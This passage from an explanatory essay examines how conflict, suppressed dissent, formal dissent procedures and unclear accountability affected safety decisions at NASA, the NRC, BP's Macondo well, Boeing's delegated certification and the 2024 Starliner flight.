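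The opposite condition is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without being punished or humiliated. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek help and discuss errors. This too is a correlation, and teams may feel safer partly because they perform well.

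Unresolved conflict also delays decisions, and the effect of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. If a launch needs everyone's approval, the rocket stays on the ground until the dispute is resolved. But a reactor that is already running usually keeps running during a dispute, so people who oppose a change can get their way by leaving the dispute unresolved, while the risk accumulates.

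### The board that hears no objection

Even if conflict harms safety reviews, a calm board is not necessarily better than a quarrelsome one. A lack of dissent, as at the Artemis II review, may only mean that people with doubts kept quiet.

While Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of the wing that foam had struck. When managers declined to request them, he wrote an email that called the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He never sent it, and later told accident investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command. Someone who looked only at the objections managers received would have underestimated how worried the engineers were.

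A lack of objections at a meeting is stronger evidence of safety when people speak up readily. In an example with invented numbers, a system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. If the fault exists, there is a 60 per cent chance that someone on the board has noticed it, and nobody objects without cause.

- If people who notice a fault speak up 90 per cent of the time, the chance that a faulty system draws no objection is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46 per cent. After a quiet meeting, the chance of a fault is 0.1 × 0.46 ÷ (0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9), or 4.9 per cent.
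- If they speak up only 20 per cent of the time, a faulty system draws no objection in 88 per cent of cases. The chance of a fault after a quiet meeting is then 8.9 per cent, hardly better than before anyone met.

The minutes of the two meetings could be identical. A chair who restores calm by discouraging objections moves the board from the first situation to the second, and will probably feel the meetings have improved.

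Experiments also suggest that early agreement can make a group worse at finding the right answer. In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision. Each member had different information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. De Wit cites the experiment as evidence for the benefits of task conflict.

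The groups in that experiment had no history together and, unlike a board, didn't have to keep working together afterwards. This is why it matters so much in practice whether board members are arguing about the valve or about its designer. On this evidence, boards need task conflict, but they also need someone to decide it and give reasons before it becomes personal. As a simple precaution, members could write down their views before the discussion starts. This follows from the experiment, but I know of no trial on real boards that supports it.

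### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA's flight readiness reviews allow formal dissent, so people who have lost an argument can still pursue it without reopening the decision at every meeting.

Under NASA's programme management rules, formal dissent is for disagreements important enough to need a decision from higher management. The two sides write a joint memorandum setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They send it to the next level of management, which decides and gives the dissenter a written answer. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far up as the Administrator. When a decision is urgent, the two sides can present the dispute in person.

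The joint memorandum is a sensible guard against advocacy because each side must sign its name to the facts that help the other. The option to disagree but support the decision is riskier, because it lets a doubtful engineer avoid a confrontation and leaves the board without the written answer that a formal dissent would have required. A procedure also doesn't guarantee that people will use it or that disputes will stay civil. NASA already had this one during the arguments over Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024.

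### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft document can use the non-concurrence process to decline to endorse it and give reasons before the agency settles its position. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

The directive on differing professional opinions, NRC (2023), sets out the steps:

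1. The dissenter first tries to settle the matter informally with a supervisor, then files a form.
2. The head of the office or region concerned, or a deputy, sets up a panel of employees who know the subject. The dissenter has a say in who sits on it.
3. The panel reports its conclusions and recommendations to that manager, who makes the decision and gives the dissenter the reasons.
4. If the decision requires further work, the manager assigns it and sets completion dates.
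5. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for offices that report directly to the commissioners, to the Commission.

The panel only advises a senior manager, who makes the decision. That manager is sometimes the head of the office whose position is in dispute, so the appeal is the main protection against a manager defending earlier work.

The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total. An earlier case, about how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, took more than 13 months. According to NRC records, the employee filed on 6 October 2008 and received the appeal decision on 20 November 2009.

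Such delays can make a dissent irrelevant. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Staff members filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. At the pace of the 2023 directive, a decision on those opinions could arrive months after the 62 days had ended.

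### Faster answers since March 2026

The NRC shortened both procedures in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the old and new times:

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to | A draft position | An established position |
| Before the change | 59 business days on past experience | Goal of 135 business days, not always met |
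| Goal since March 2026 | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |

Staff assigned to a dissent now work only on it until they finish, instead of handling it on top of their normal jobs as before. They also check whether the agency has already answered the same point. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, so serious ones get more resources.

Some of the pressure for speed came from outside the NRC. The ADVANCE Act, a US law, directed the agency to keep the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance, and a presidential order called for greater efficiency. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also recommended quicker decisions, responses proportionate to safety significance and "off-ramps" for settling disputes without escalation. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News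 that many of the disputes were not very significant for safety and that the reviews would remain thorough.

A quick answer has advantages for a dissenter, especially in a case like Palo Verde, but there is little evidence that faster answers will be as good. The NRC had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. That average doesn't show whether the answers were right, and neither trial involved a differing professional opinion.

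Screening also has a weakness, because people often disagree about how important a risk is. The NRC's risk calculation for Davis-Besse left out corrosion. If an employee had objected to that omission, anyone relying on the same calculation might have given the objection a low ranking. Letting dissenters see and contest the ranking would reduce this danger.

### Few dissents, and the fear of retaliation

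According to Nuclear News, NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The low number could mean that supervisors settle most disputes informally, as the rules intend. It could also mean that staff think formal dissent is useless or bad for their careers.

The NRC has studied the second possibility. Its 2023 directive cites a June 2018 study of reprisal and the "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns, and says that the revision addresses issues from that study and from staff surveys. In a November 2018 review, the NRC also collected staff concerns about the procedures and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones.

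The NRC directive forbids harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination against anyone who takes part in a differing professional opinion. Managers must act on allegations, for example by referring them to the agency's inspector general. The directive also provides for statistics on how many people allege reprisal, how many investigations follow and how many allegations investigators substantiate.

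The number of allegations can overstate or understate retaliation. A poor appraisal after a dissent may have another cause, and people who expect retaliation may never dissent and so never appear in the statistics. It would be more informative to follow dissenters' appraisals and promotions for several years, compare them with those of similar colleagues, and publish how often a dissent changed the decision.

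## Unclear accountability and independent technical authority

A formal dissent works only if it reaches someone with the power to settle it. In some organisations, staff can name the project's manager but not the person who can stop work over a bad test result.

### Four roles in one decision

Every launch or release decision involves four roles, which people easily confuse:

- Doing the work, such as testing a valve and writing up the result.
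- Advising, which means giving an expert opinion that others may reject.
- Deciding whether the launch goes ahead.
- Answering for the result, which means explaining the decision afterwards and bearing the consequences if it was a bad one.

One person can hold several of these roles. Whoever makes a decision should normally also answer for the result, since someone who won't have to explain a decision has less reason to examine it. It is riskier to let the engineers who did the work decide whether it is good enough. Someone with a veto has a limited share in the decision, because they can stop a launch but can't order one.

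A safety review can miss a problem when two people each believe the other is responsible for the decision. Suppose a valve report contains one odd reading. The design office signs it, expecting the safety office to look into the reading, and the safety office signs because the design office already has. The chair sees both signatures and assumes both offices checked the report, but neither has looked into the reading.

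Suppose, as an illustration, that a reviewer with sole responsibility catches 90 per cent of faults. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each relies on the other and catches only 60 per cent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, which is worse than one careful reviewer. Adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 68 per cent.

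Even when everyone knows who makes the decision, a review can fail if that person's pay depends on meeting a deadline. Suppose a manager gets a bonus for launching in June, and a doubtful part has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the vehicle. Launching on time gives the manager a 99 per cent chance of collecting the bonus without an accident, while the crew bears most of the risk. The bonus can sway even a sincere manager, because it affects which doubts seem worth a month's delay.

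### Who was in charge of the Macondo well?

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven men died, and the spill was the largest offshore in US history. BP designed the well and hired the contractors. Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement, which failed to seal the bottom of the well. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examines in detail who was responsible for what.

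Until the end of March, one BP manager, Ian Little, supervised both John Guide, who led operations on the well, and David Sims, who led the engineering. At the beginning of April, BP split its exploration unit into separate engineering and operations branches. Sims moved to operations and became Guide's boss. Gregg Walz, who had not worked on Macondo before March, took over the engineers and reported to another manager, John Sprague. The lowest-ranking manager in charge of both operations and engineering was now Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice-president for drilling and completions in the Gulf.

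The team was then preparing for temporary abandonment, in which a crew seals a well so the rig can leave. On 12 April one of BP's well site leaders, who represented the company on the rig, complained that they were "in the dark" about the coming steps. Brian Morel, an engineer who had graduated in 2005, sent a first draft of the procedure that day. The draft did not include a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. The next day, another well site leader asked for the test.

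By 15 April, Morel had added the test, moved a cement plug more than 2,000 feet deeper and changed the order of the steps. The federal regulator approved the plan on 16 April in less than 80 minutes. On the morning of 20 April, Morel sent the rig a different version, which had the crew begin replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater before the test instead of after it. None of BP's engineers on shore appears to have reviewed the procedure carefully.

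Guide wrote to Sims on 17 April that the well site leaders were exasperated by the last-minute changes, and that one had described the work as "flying by the seat of our pants". He blamed the chaos on "paranoia" among the engineering leadership. He then asked, "What is my authority?" He said he had not known what he could and couldn't do since the split.

Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice and would talk that afternoon. He thought nothing had changed between engineering and operations, and that the state of the well made some late changes unavoidable. He said purely operational decisions were Guide's to make, but if Guide and Walz could not agree on an engineering matter, "Jon or me gets involved", meaning Sprague or Sims.

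That answer named two people from different branches and did not establish which of them would decide. Guide later told investigators that this was what had worried him. Sims said he had taken the email as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support that reading. The Chief Counsel's team still saw no reason BP could not have paused the work while the planning caught up.

### Tasks that nobody owned

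Several safety tasks at Macondo had no clear owner. After the blowout, the senior drilling engineer Mark Hafle told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with the company's drilling safety standards. Sims said it was more a case of "we are all accountable". BP's own standards required a formal risk assessment of the cement barriers, but apparently nobody on the team brought this up. The assessment might have led them to run an extra check on the cement.

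During the negative pressure test on 20 April, the drill pipe showed a pressure of 1,400 pounds per square inch, when a sealed well should have shown none. A Transocean supervisor attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which fluid higher up was pressing on a rubber seal. BP's two well site leaders accepted this explanation and declared the test a success. O'Bryan and Sims, both engineers, were visiting the rig that day, but nobody asked their opinion.

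Afterwards each company blamed the other. Transocean argued that its men were "tradesmen" not competent to interpret such a test. Guide insisted that they were competent to see the problem. BP managers thought the well site leaders should have called the shore, but could not name a company policy that required it. The well site leaders had treated the supervisor's advice as a decision.

Other advisers had reasons to say little. Halliburton's engineer on the project did not suggest the extra check on the cement, later explaining that he "was never asked". Some officials at the federal regulator recognised risks in the well's design but did not recommend changes. One explained that he might be held responsible if his suggestion caused problems. Regulators will probably give less advice if they fear being blamed for it but not for staying silent.

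BP's review system also focused too much on the period before drilling. Outside specialists had to review a well's design before drilling began, but there was no such review once drilling was under way. A separate process controlled changes to the approved design, but not to procedures such as temporary abandonment. Almost every decision that the Chief Counsel's team identified as a possible contributor to the blowout was made after drilling had started.

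### How much the reorganisation explains

The Chief Counsel's team concluded that BP's handling of authority created confusion, but did not claim to know whether the new structure was better or worse than the old one. Guide and Sims both thought the new structure had slowed decisions, though slower decisions are not necessarily unsafe. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, an announcement from the chief counsel's law firm, Bartlit Beck, makes the stronger claim that the reorganisation appears to have affected decisions in the weeks before the blowout.

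Nearly all the risky decisions came in those weeks, which is consistent with the reorganisation having contributed to them. But the team was also finishing the well then, so many of the decisions would have come at that time under any structure. Some of the trouble had started earlier, when the rig crew struggled with an engineer's procedures in early March. O'Bryan also worried that late plans were causing problems on other rigs. The reorganisation probably made an existing weakness worse, but the investigators' broader conclusion doesn't depend on it. They held that the blowout happened in large part because the companies had spread knowledge, responsibility and ownership of safety too thinly among themselves.

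Pay and cost could have affected the same decisions. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig. The well was at least 38 days late and had cost more than $142 million, against a planned $96 million. Senior drilling staff could earn bonuses of over $100,000, based partly on evaluations that measured how fast and cheaply they drilled. In early 2010, Sims listed finishing wells within their target times as the first priority for himself and Guide. The evaluation forms listed safety first, but measured it mainly by injuries and safety meetings, which reveal little about the risk of a blowout.

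The Chief Counsel's team listed nine decisions that raised the risk when a safer option was available, and judged that seven of them saved time. One concerned centralisers, devices that hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it. Guide opposed fitting more of them, partly because it would take ten hours and cost about $220,000 in rig hire. He told investigators that waiting carried its own risks, but his team had never weighed those risks systematically.

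Almost everyone involved denied feeling unusual time or cost pressure. The investigators inferred only that the overruns had some effect on decisions, "conscious or unconscious". The evidence seems to support little more than that, particularly because the investigators chose the nine decisions knowing what had happened to the well.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

At Macondo, people disagreed about who held which role. Boeing's certification system defines roles in writing but gives some employees two conflicting roles.

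To certify an airliner, a manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, must find that it does. Congress has allowed regulators to delegate such work since the 1920s. Under an arrangement Boeing has had since 2009, more than 1,000 of its people, called unit members, can inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. When they do so, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, although it still employs them.

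The arrangement gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well. It also means that a unit member who refuses an approval may delay a colleague's project and annoy the supervisor who sets the member's pay. The FAA's rules forbid the company to interfere with these decisions, but the company still has an incentive to do so.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review. The expert panel read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

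Boeing had already made some changes. In 2021 it separated the administration of the unit from the design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members with concerns. The panel agreed that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that it had not removed them:

- Retaliation was still possible through salaries and through the rankings that decide who goes on furlough.
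- Some unit members who had raised concerns noticed a change in their managers' behaviour, or received new assignments they had not asked for.
- An engineer's ordinary supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, could take part in the annual audit of their work for the FAA.
- Some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors, despite the new structure on paper.

FAA managers had sometimes weakened the system too. Interviewees at the agency described cases where managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Engineers who have seen this happen have less reason to risk an argument over the next approval.

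The panel's evidence has limits. The panel reported that "some" unit members had these experiences but not how many. It analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions but did not say what share of unit members had felt undue pressure from the company, so readers can't tell how common it was or whether it was falling. The panel had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for measures of whether its changes were working, but the company supplied none.

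Executive pay was another indication of priorities. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 per cent of the 2022 annual bonus award. Executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for a long-term award, but attending a course is weak evidence of how someone would handle an unwelcome finding.

Boeing replied that it had supported the review openly and taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, "but there is more work to do", according to a statement quoted in NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture 'Inadequate and Confusing'*. The FAA had accepted all 53 recommendations by September 2024, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency promised to track the completion of each one. Completion is easier to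 verify than whether unit members now feel free to refuse an approval. Checking whether they do would require the kind of figures Boeing had not given the panel.

### The Columbia board's proposal

A Boeing employee can hold a decision-making role while depending on the company that wants a particular decision. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a similar dependence at NASA. The safety staff who supported the space shuttle relied on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, which weakened their position as independent advisers. The head of safety at NASA headquarters set policy but was not responsible for carrying it out.

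Responsibility for the foam problem had also shifted between the office in charge of the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew) and the external tank office. The office that should have combined their work was not continuously responsible for doing so.

The Board recommended a technical authority, an office with power over technical requirements and waivers but no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. Its minimum duties fall into four groups:

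- It would maintain the shuttle's technical standards and be the only office that could waive them.
- It would decide what counted as an anomaly.
- It would own the system for analysing failures and reporting hazards, study trends in risk, and analyse hazards across the whole vehicle.
- It would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and approve the terms for recertifying the fleet.

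The power to define anomalies could have mattered most for Columbia. In October 2002 the shuttle programme's own control board declined to classify the foam loss as an anomaly. Under the proposal, an office with no launch schedule to meet would have made that decision. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, told Warwick of Flight International.

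NASA now has technical authorities, who take part in the readiness reviews for its commercial crew flights and are funded separately, as the Board proposed. But the chair of a review can accept a risk that an office has raised as an exception, so an office that withholds its full endorsement doesn't always have a veto. The power to waive a technical standard is separate, and a programme can let its manager accept some risks without also giving the manager that power.

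### What independence costs

Independence can leave reviewers with less knowledge of the system and less influence over the people who build it. An engineer who works on a valve every day notices things that never reach a report. A separate review office may hear about the valve only when the design is finished and expensive to change. The designers may also see the office's staff as outsiders to satisfy with paperwork.

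Some of the evidence supports this objection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself found that NASA had separated its system safety engineers from mainstream engineering and that they were too weak to affect the shuttle's design. The outside adviser on the Nimrod safety case approved the work without reading the reports. At Boeing, some engineers hesitated to talk to unit members about compliance in case the conversation looked like interference. The FAA panel thought a lack of open discussion during design might be hampering the engineering.

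The Columbia proposal answers part of the objection by giving the technical authority regular technical work. People who run the hazard analyses and study trends across flights will learn the vehicle from the data instead of depending on a presentation the week before launch. Their power over waivers also gives designers who may need one a reason to talk to them early. But a badly informed veto can still do harm by delaying a repair or forcing a design change that adds a new fault.

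These are single cases, and none compares similar programmes with and without an independent authority. The objection is strongest against reviewers who only advise and arrive late. They would do better working among the engineers, provided that someone else pays them and decides their promotions. They also need time to read the files and attend the tests, or they will know no more than an outsider.

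### One launch decision, allocated

The following invented example shows who holds each role in the launch of a capsule carrying four astronauts on 10 June. Amara Cole heads the space agency's crewed flights, and the others report to her only where noted in the table.

| Role | Holder | Powers and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decider | Amara Cole | Approves or refuses the launch and answers for the result. Cannot launch over a veto. Her bonus does not depend on the date. |
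| Veto | Tomas Lind, technical authority | Alone can waive a technical requirement or extend the date of an open item. Can stop a launch but not order one. Headquarters pays him and assesses his work. |
| Presenter | Priya Nair, programme manager | Makes the case that the capsule is safe and reports to Cole. Controls the budget and schedule. |
| Adviser | Daniel Reyes, head of safety | Gives a written opinion, which Cole must answer in writing if she rejects it. Reports to headquarters. |

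Three items are still open two weeks before the launch. Each has one owner, who can ask for help but can't pass on the responsibility without Lind's agreement.

| Open item | Owner | Due | Evidence needed to close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cabin valve may stick below 5°C | J. Moss | 1 June | 59 cold tests without a failure |
| A new supplier made the parachute lines | S. Weber | 3 June | Samples from every batch meet the strength standard |
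| The backup computer has not run the latest software | L. Haddad | 5 June | A full simulated flight without an unexplained error |

The number of valve tests is based on a limit that the programme set in advance. If the valve stuck once in 20 attempts on average, the chance of it never sticking in 59 tests would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Passing all 59 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the valve sticks less often than that.

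The route of appeal is also fixed in advance. An engineer who thinks an item has been wrongly closed writes to Lind, who must reply within two working days. If the engineer is still not satisfied, the dispute goes to the head of the agency, to whom Nair can also appeal against a veto. The launch cannot go ahead until the head of the agency answers. If the head overrules the veto, he or she signs the decision and is accountable for the result instead of Cole.

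Suppose the parachute lines and the software pass, but by 1 June Moss has completed only 40 valve tests. Nair asks to close the item because there have been no failures. Lind refuses because he calculates that a valve that sticks once in 20 attempts would still have about a 13 per cent chance of passing 40 tests. He offers a waiver for this flight on condition that the valve stays above 5°C until launch, and gives Moss until 20 June to finish the remaining 19 tests.

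Reyes supports the waiver in writing. On 9 June, with a forecast of 12°C, Cole accepts the remaining risk and approves the launch. If the valve temperature falls to 4°C overnight, the condition fails and the launch stops. Nair can ask for another waiver, but only Lind can grant it, and the 40 tests Moss has already run aren't enough on their own to justify it.

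## The 2024 Starliner crewed flight: four factors in one case

NASA had separately funded technical authorities, a formal dissent procedure and written rules for readiness reviews when it launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. NASA and Boeing spent the summer deciding, often in angry meetings, whether the capsule could safely bring the crew home, and it landed without them. Nobody was injured, but in February 2026 NASA placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap and published an investigation that found problems with deadlines, documents, conflict and accountability.

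### Faults on two flights without a crew

Starliner has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, whose small thrusters steer the craft in space. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, tests before the first flight showed that those thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Qualification testing shows that a part works in the conditions it will meet, so a thruster outside its limits may still work but has not been shown to.

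The first flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that a clock error kept the guidance software from timing a crucial engine burn. The thrusters fired far too often, the capsule entered the wrong orbit and ten thrusters failed. The three main anomalies that NASA and Boeing asked a joint team to review were two software errors and a loss of radio contact with the ground, and did not include the thruster failures.

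In August 2021, 13 of the 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during countdown checks for the second flight, and managers called off the launch. The flight took place in May 2022 with a different service module and went largely to plan, except that three more thrusters failed.

The clock error had overworked the thrusters, so it was an easy explanation for the first failures. Failures on a flight without that error were a reason to doubt that explanation. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote to staff that the inquiries after the two flights often stopped at the immediate cause. Investigators then applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained, and in some cases they got even the immediate cause wrong.

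NASA went on to accept the risk of thruster trouble for the crewed flight without solving the heat problem.

### The crewed flight

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched for a stay of 8 to 14 days. During the mission, seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked. The helium pressurises the propellant.

When the five thrusters failed near the station, Starliner could no longer move forward and had only weak control of its pitch and yaw. Wilmore flew it by hand while the crew and controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and the capsule then docked.

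According to the investigators' most probable explanation, some of the oxidiser vaporised on its way to the thrusters, and Teflon parts in the valves deformed and restricted its flow (SpaceQ, 2026). The guidance system probably added to the strain by firing the thrusters so often. Engineers were still looking for the root cause when the report came out.

Engineers tested thrusters on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico while managers debated the return. The leaders of Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program were ready to undock. The station programme, NASA's flight operations staff and the technical authorities felt those leaders were undervaluing or ignoring their concerns.

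NASA sent the capsule back without the astronauts in September, 93 days after launch. During the descent a thruster in the crew module failed to fire, leaving one control axis with no backup. The investigators concluded that if the remaining thruster had also failed, any crew aboard would have been lost. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

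### What the investigators examined

NASA chartered an independent Program Investigation Team in February 2025 to examine the technical, organisational and cultural causes. The team finished in November 2025, and NASA published the team's 312-page report on 19 February 2026. For the organisational part, the team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. NASA blacked out many passages, mostly in the technical sections.

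The investigators named three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract had left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft or enough data.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it relied on subcontractors without overseeing them properly, so the thrusters operated outside the range of their qualification.
- The Commercial Crew Program's culture put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigour.

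Their 61 recommendations include qualification tests that better match flight conditions and more frequent measurements from the thrusters. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* describes the organisational recommendations, which include that NASA should write a plan for rebuilding trust and hold a day on which leaders and staff stop normal work to discuss accountability. Others are that it should regularly check how people are coping, rotate high-pressure jobs and protect time for analysis.

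The interviewees are unnamed and knew how the flight had ended, which may have affected their memories. Isaacman's letter to staff is a separate source. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, the team had finished before he took office, so he didn't shape its findings. He was also free to criticise decisions he hadn't made.

In *NASA on Starliner*, Zimmerman points out a difficulty with the first root cause. NASA gave SpaceX the same freedom as Boeing, and SpaceX built a capsule that works. He concludes that Boeing was the problem and that closer supervision would punish good companies along with bad ones.

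Light oversight can leave NASA unaware that a company is struggling, though it doesn't always produce an unsafe capsule. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by NASA's inspector general, adds that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because Boeing had long experience and used components that had flown before. The same contract model may therefore have been riskier with the company NASA trusted more.

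### Always a few months from launch

In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months, or about two thirds of the time. If an engineer had proposed nine months of thruster tests in any of those months, the tests would have ended at least three months after the planned launch, so accepting them would have meant announcing a delay. If the programme had known from the start that it had five years, the same tests would have fitted easily.

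The investigators wrote that being so close to launch for so long "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and contributed to fatigue and distrust. Isaacman wrote that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

This is some of the best evidence available on what happens when an organisation keeps resetting a launch date. The 41 months were counted, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Fatigue is harder to assess, because the count doesn't show whether decisions made close to a launch date were worse than those made further from one.

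The inspector general reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that the auditors blamed the flight's poor performance partly on unrealistic schedules that Boeing had set and NASA had accepted, and on pressure to keep to them.

Managers gave up a launch date when a fault was clear enough, as with the stuck valves in 2021. The possible overheating was more open to interpretation, as was the effect of cold on Challenger's O-rings.

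Schedule pressure does not fully explain the case, because the push to bring the crew home in Starliner came after the launch. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so that a problem with one would not leave it without transport. Witnesses told the investigators that it was widely believed that managers in the Commercial Crew Program would succeed only if Starliner launched. Schedule pressure probably had more to do with accepting the thruster risk before launch, while the wish to keep a second company better fits the later push to return the crew in Starliner.

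### What the risk documents left out

The investigators' most serious finding about documentation concerns the decision to accept the thruster risk. They wrote that by leaving the heat problem unresolved, NASA was "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks".

Severity matters here because spare thrusters protect a spacecraft well only if they fail independently. If each of five thrusters had a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail on about one flight in 10 billion. If one source of heat can disable all of them, the chance of losing all five is roughly the chance of that much heat, which might be 1 in 100. A board told only that a thruster may fail can't tell which of these risks it is accepting.

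A second gap concerned the engine burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. NASA required the propulsion system to be able to perform this burn even after two failures. The design had not met this requirement since early development, but nobody identified the problem until shortly before the crewed launch.

NASA had also limited what it could learn. Zimmerman quotes the investigators as saying that the programme's agreements barred NASA's teams from giving feedback during key design phases. The teams also could not insist on answers to the comments they submitted. Later, NASA did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations.

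The investigators found that selective data sharing during the flight deepened the mistrust between NASA and Boeing. Some interviewees suspected they were receiving filtered or sanitised information. Others said colleagues had dismissed questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope", and that there was no system for making sure the questions were answered. This testimony is evidence of how people experienced the reviews, and much weaker evidence that someone hid a result that would have changed the decision.

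### Shouting, lobbying and silence

Interviewees described yelling in meetings about the crew's return, and several mentioned the unprofessional behaviour without being asked. One said that some people "just don't like each other very much" and that this had shown during the flight. This suggests that some of the relationship conflict began before the thruster dispute.

The technical dispute was real, though, and *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints the investigators' description of it. Operational leaders at Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program consistently said they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. Many colleagues thought this was premature while the thruster failures remained unresolved.

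Some interviewees saw the leaders' optimistic presentations as lobbying. Others felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal of the burden of proof after Challenger.

According to the investigators, people in the organisation stayed silent because they believed leaders had made up their minds. "People said, 'Why bother?'" one interviewee recalled. Another compared opposing the leaders to pushing a rock uphill.

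The leaders' attitude may have a less cynical explanation. Some interviewees pointed out that several of the leaders had worked on the space shuttle, whose crews sometimes had no refuge in orbit and no other way home. On those flights, the crew had to accept some risk on the return, but Starliner's crew could wait on the station for another spacecraft.

An interviewee quoted in The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space* said there was no "clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA's formal dissent procedure is less useful when the disagreement also involves a contractor and several NASA programmes share the decision.

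Meetings took up time needed for analysis. The Starliner mission management team published no agenda, so people attended every meeting in case the decision on how the crew would return was made there. Technical teams said they didn't have enough time between meetings to evaluate the data.

Anonymous press accounts from 2024 are broadly consistent with this but are weaker evidence. FOX6's *Boeing, NASA execs reportedly fought in meetings* relays a New York Post story in which a NASA executive called the talks heated and said Boeing was convinced the capsule could bring the astronauts home.

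### Nobody declared a mishap

The investigators found that the Commercial Crew Program, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, which made it unclear who had authority over decisions. NASA could have clarified this by declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" after the capsule docked, but it did neither.

Type A, NASA's highest class of mishap, includes any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage and any unexpected departure from controlled flight. The losses of Challenger and Columbia were Type A mishaps, as was a recent wheels-up aircraft landing that injured nobody. Isaacman wrote that Starliner's costs had exceeded the Type A threshold a hundredfold, which would put them at about $200 million.

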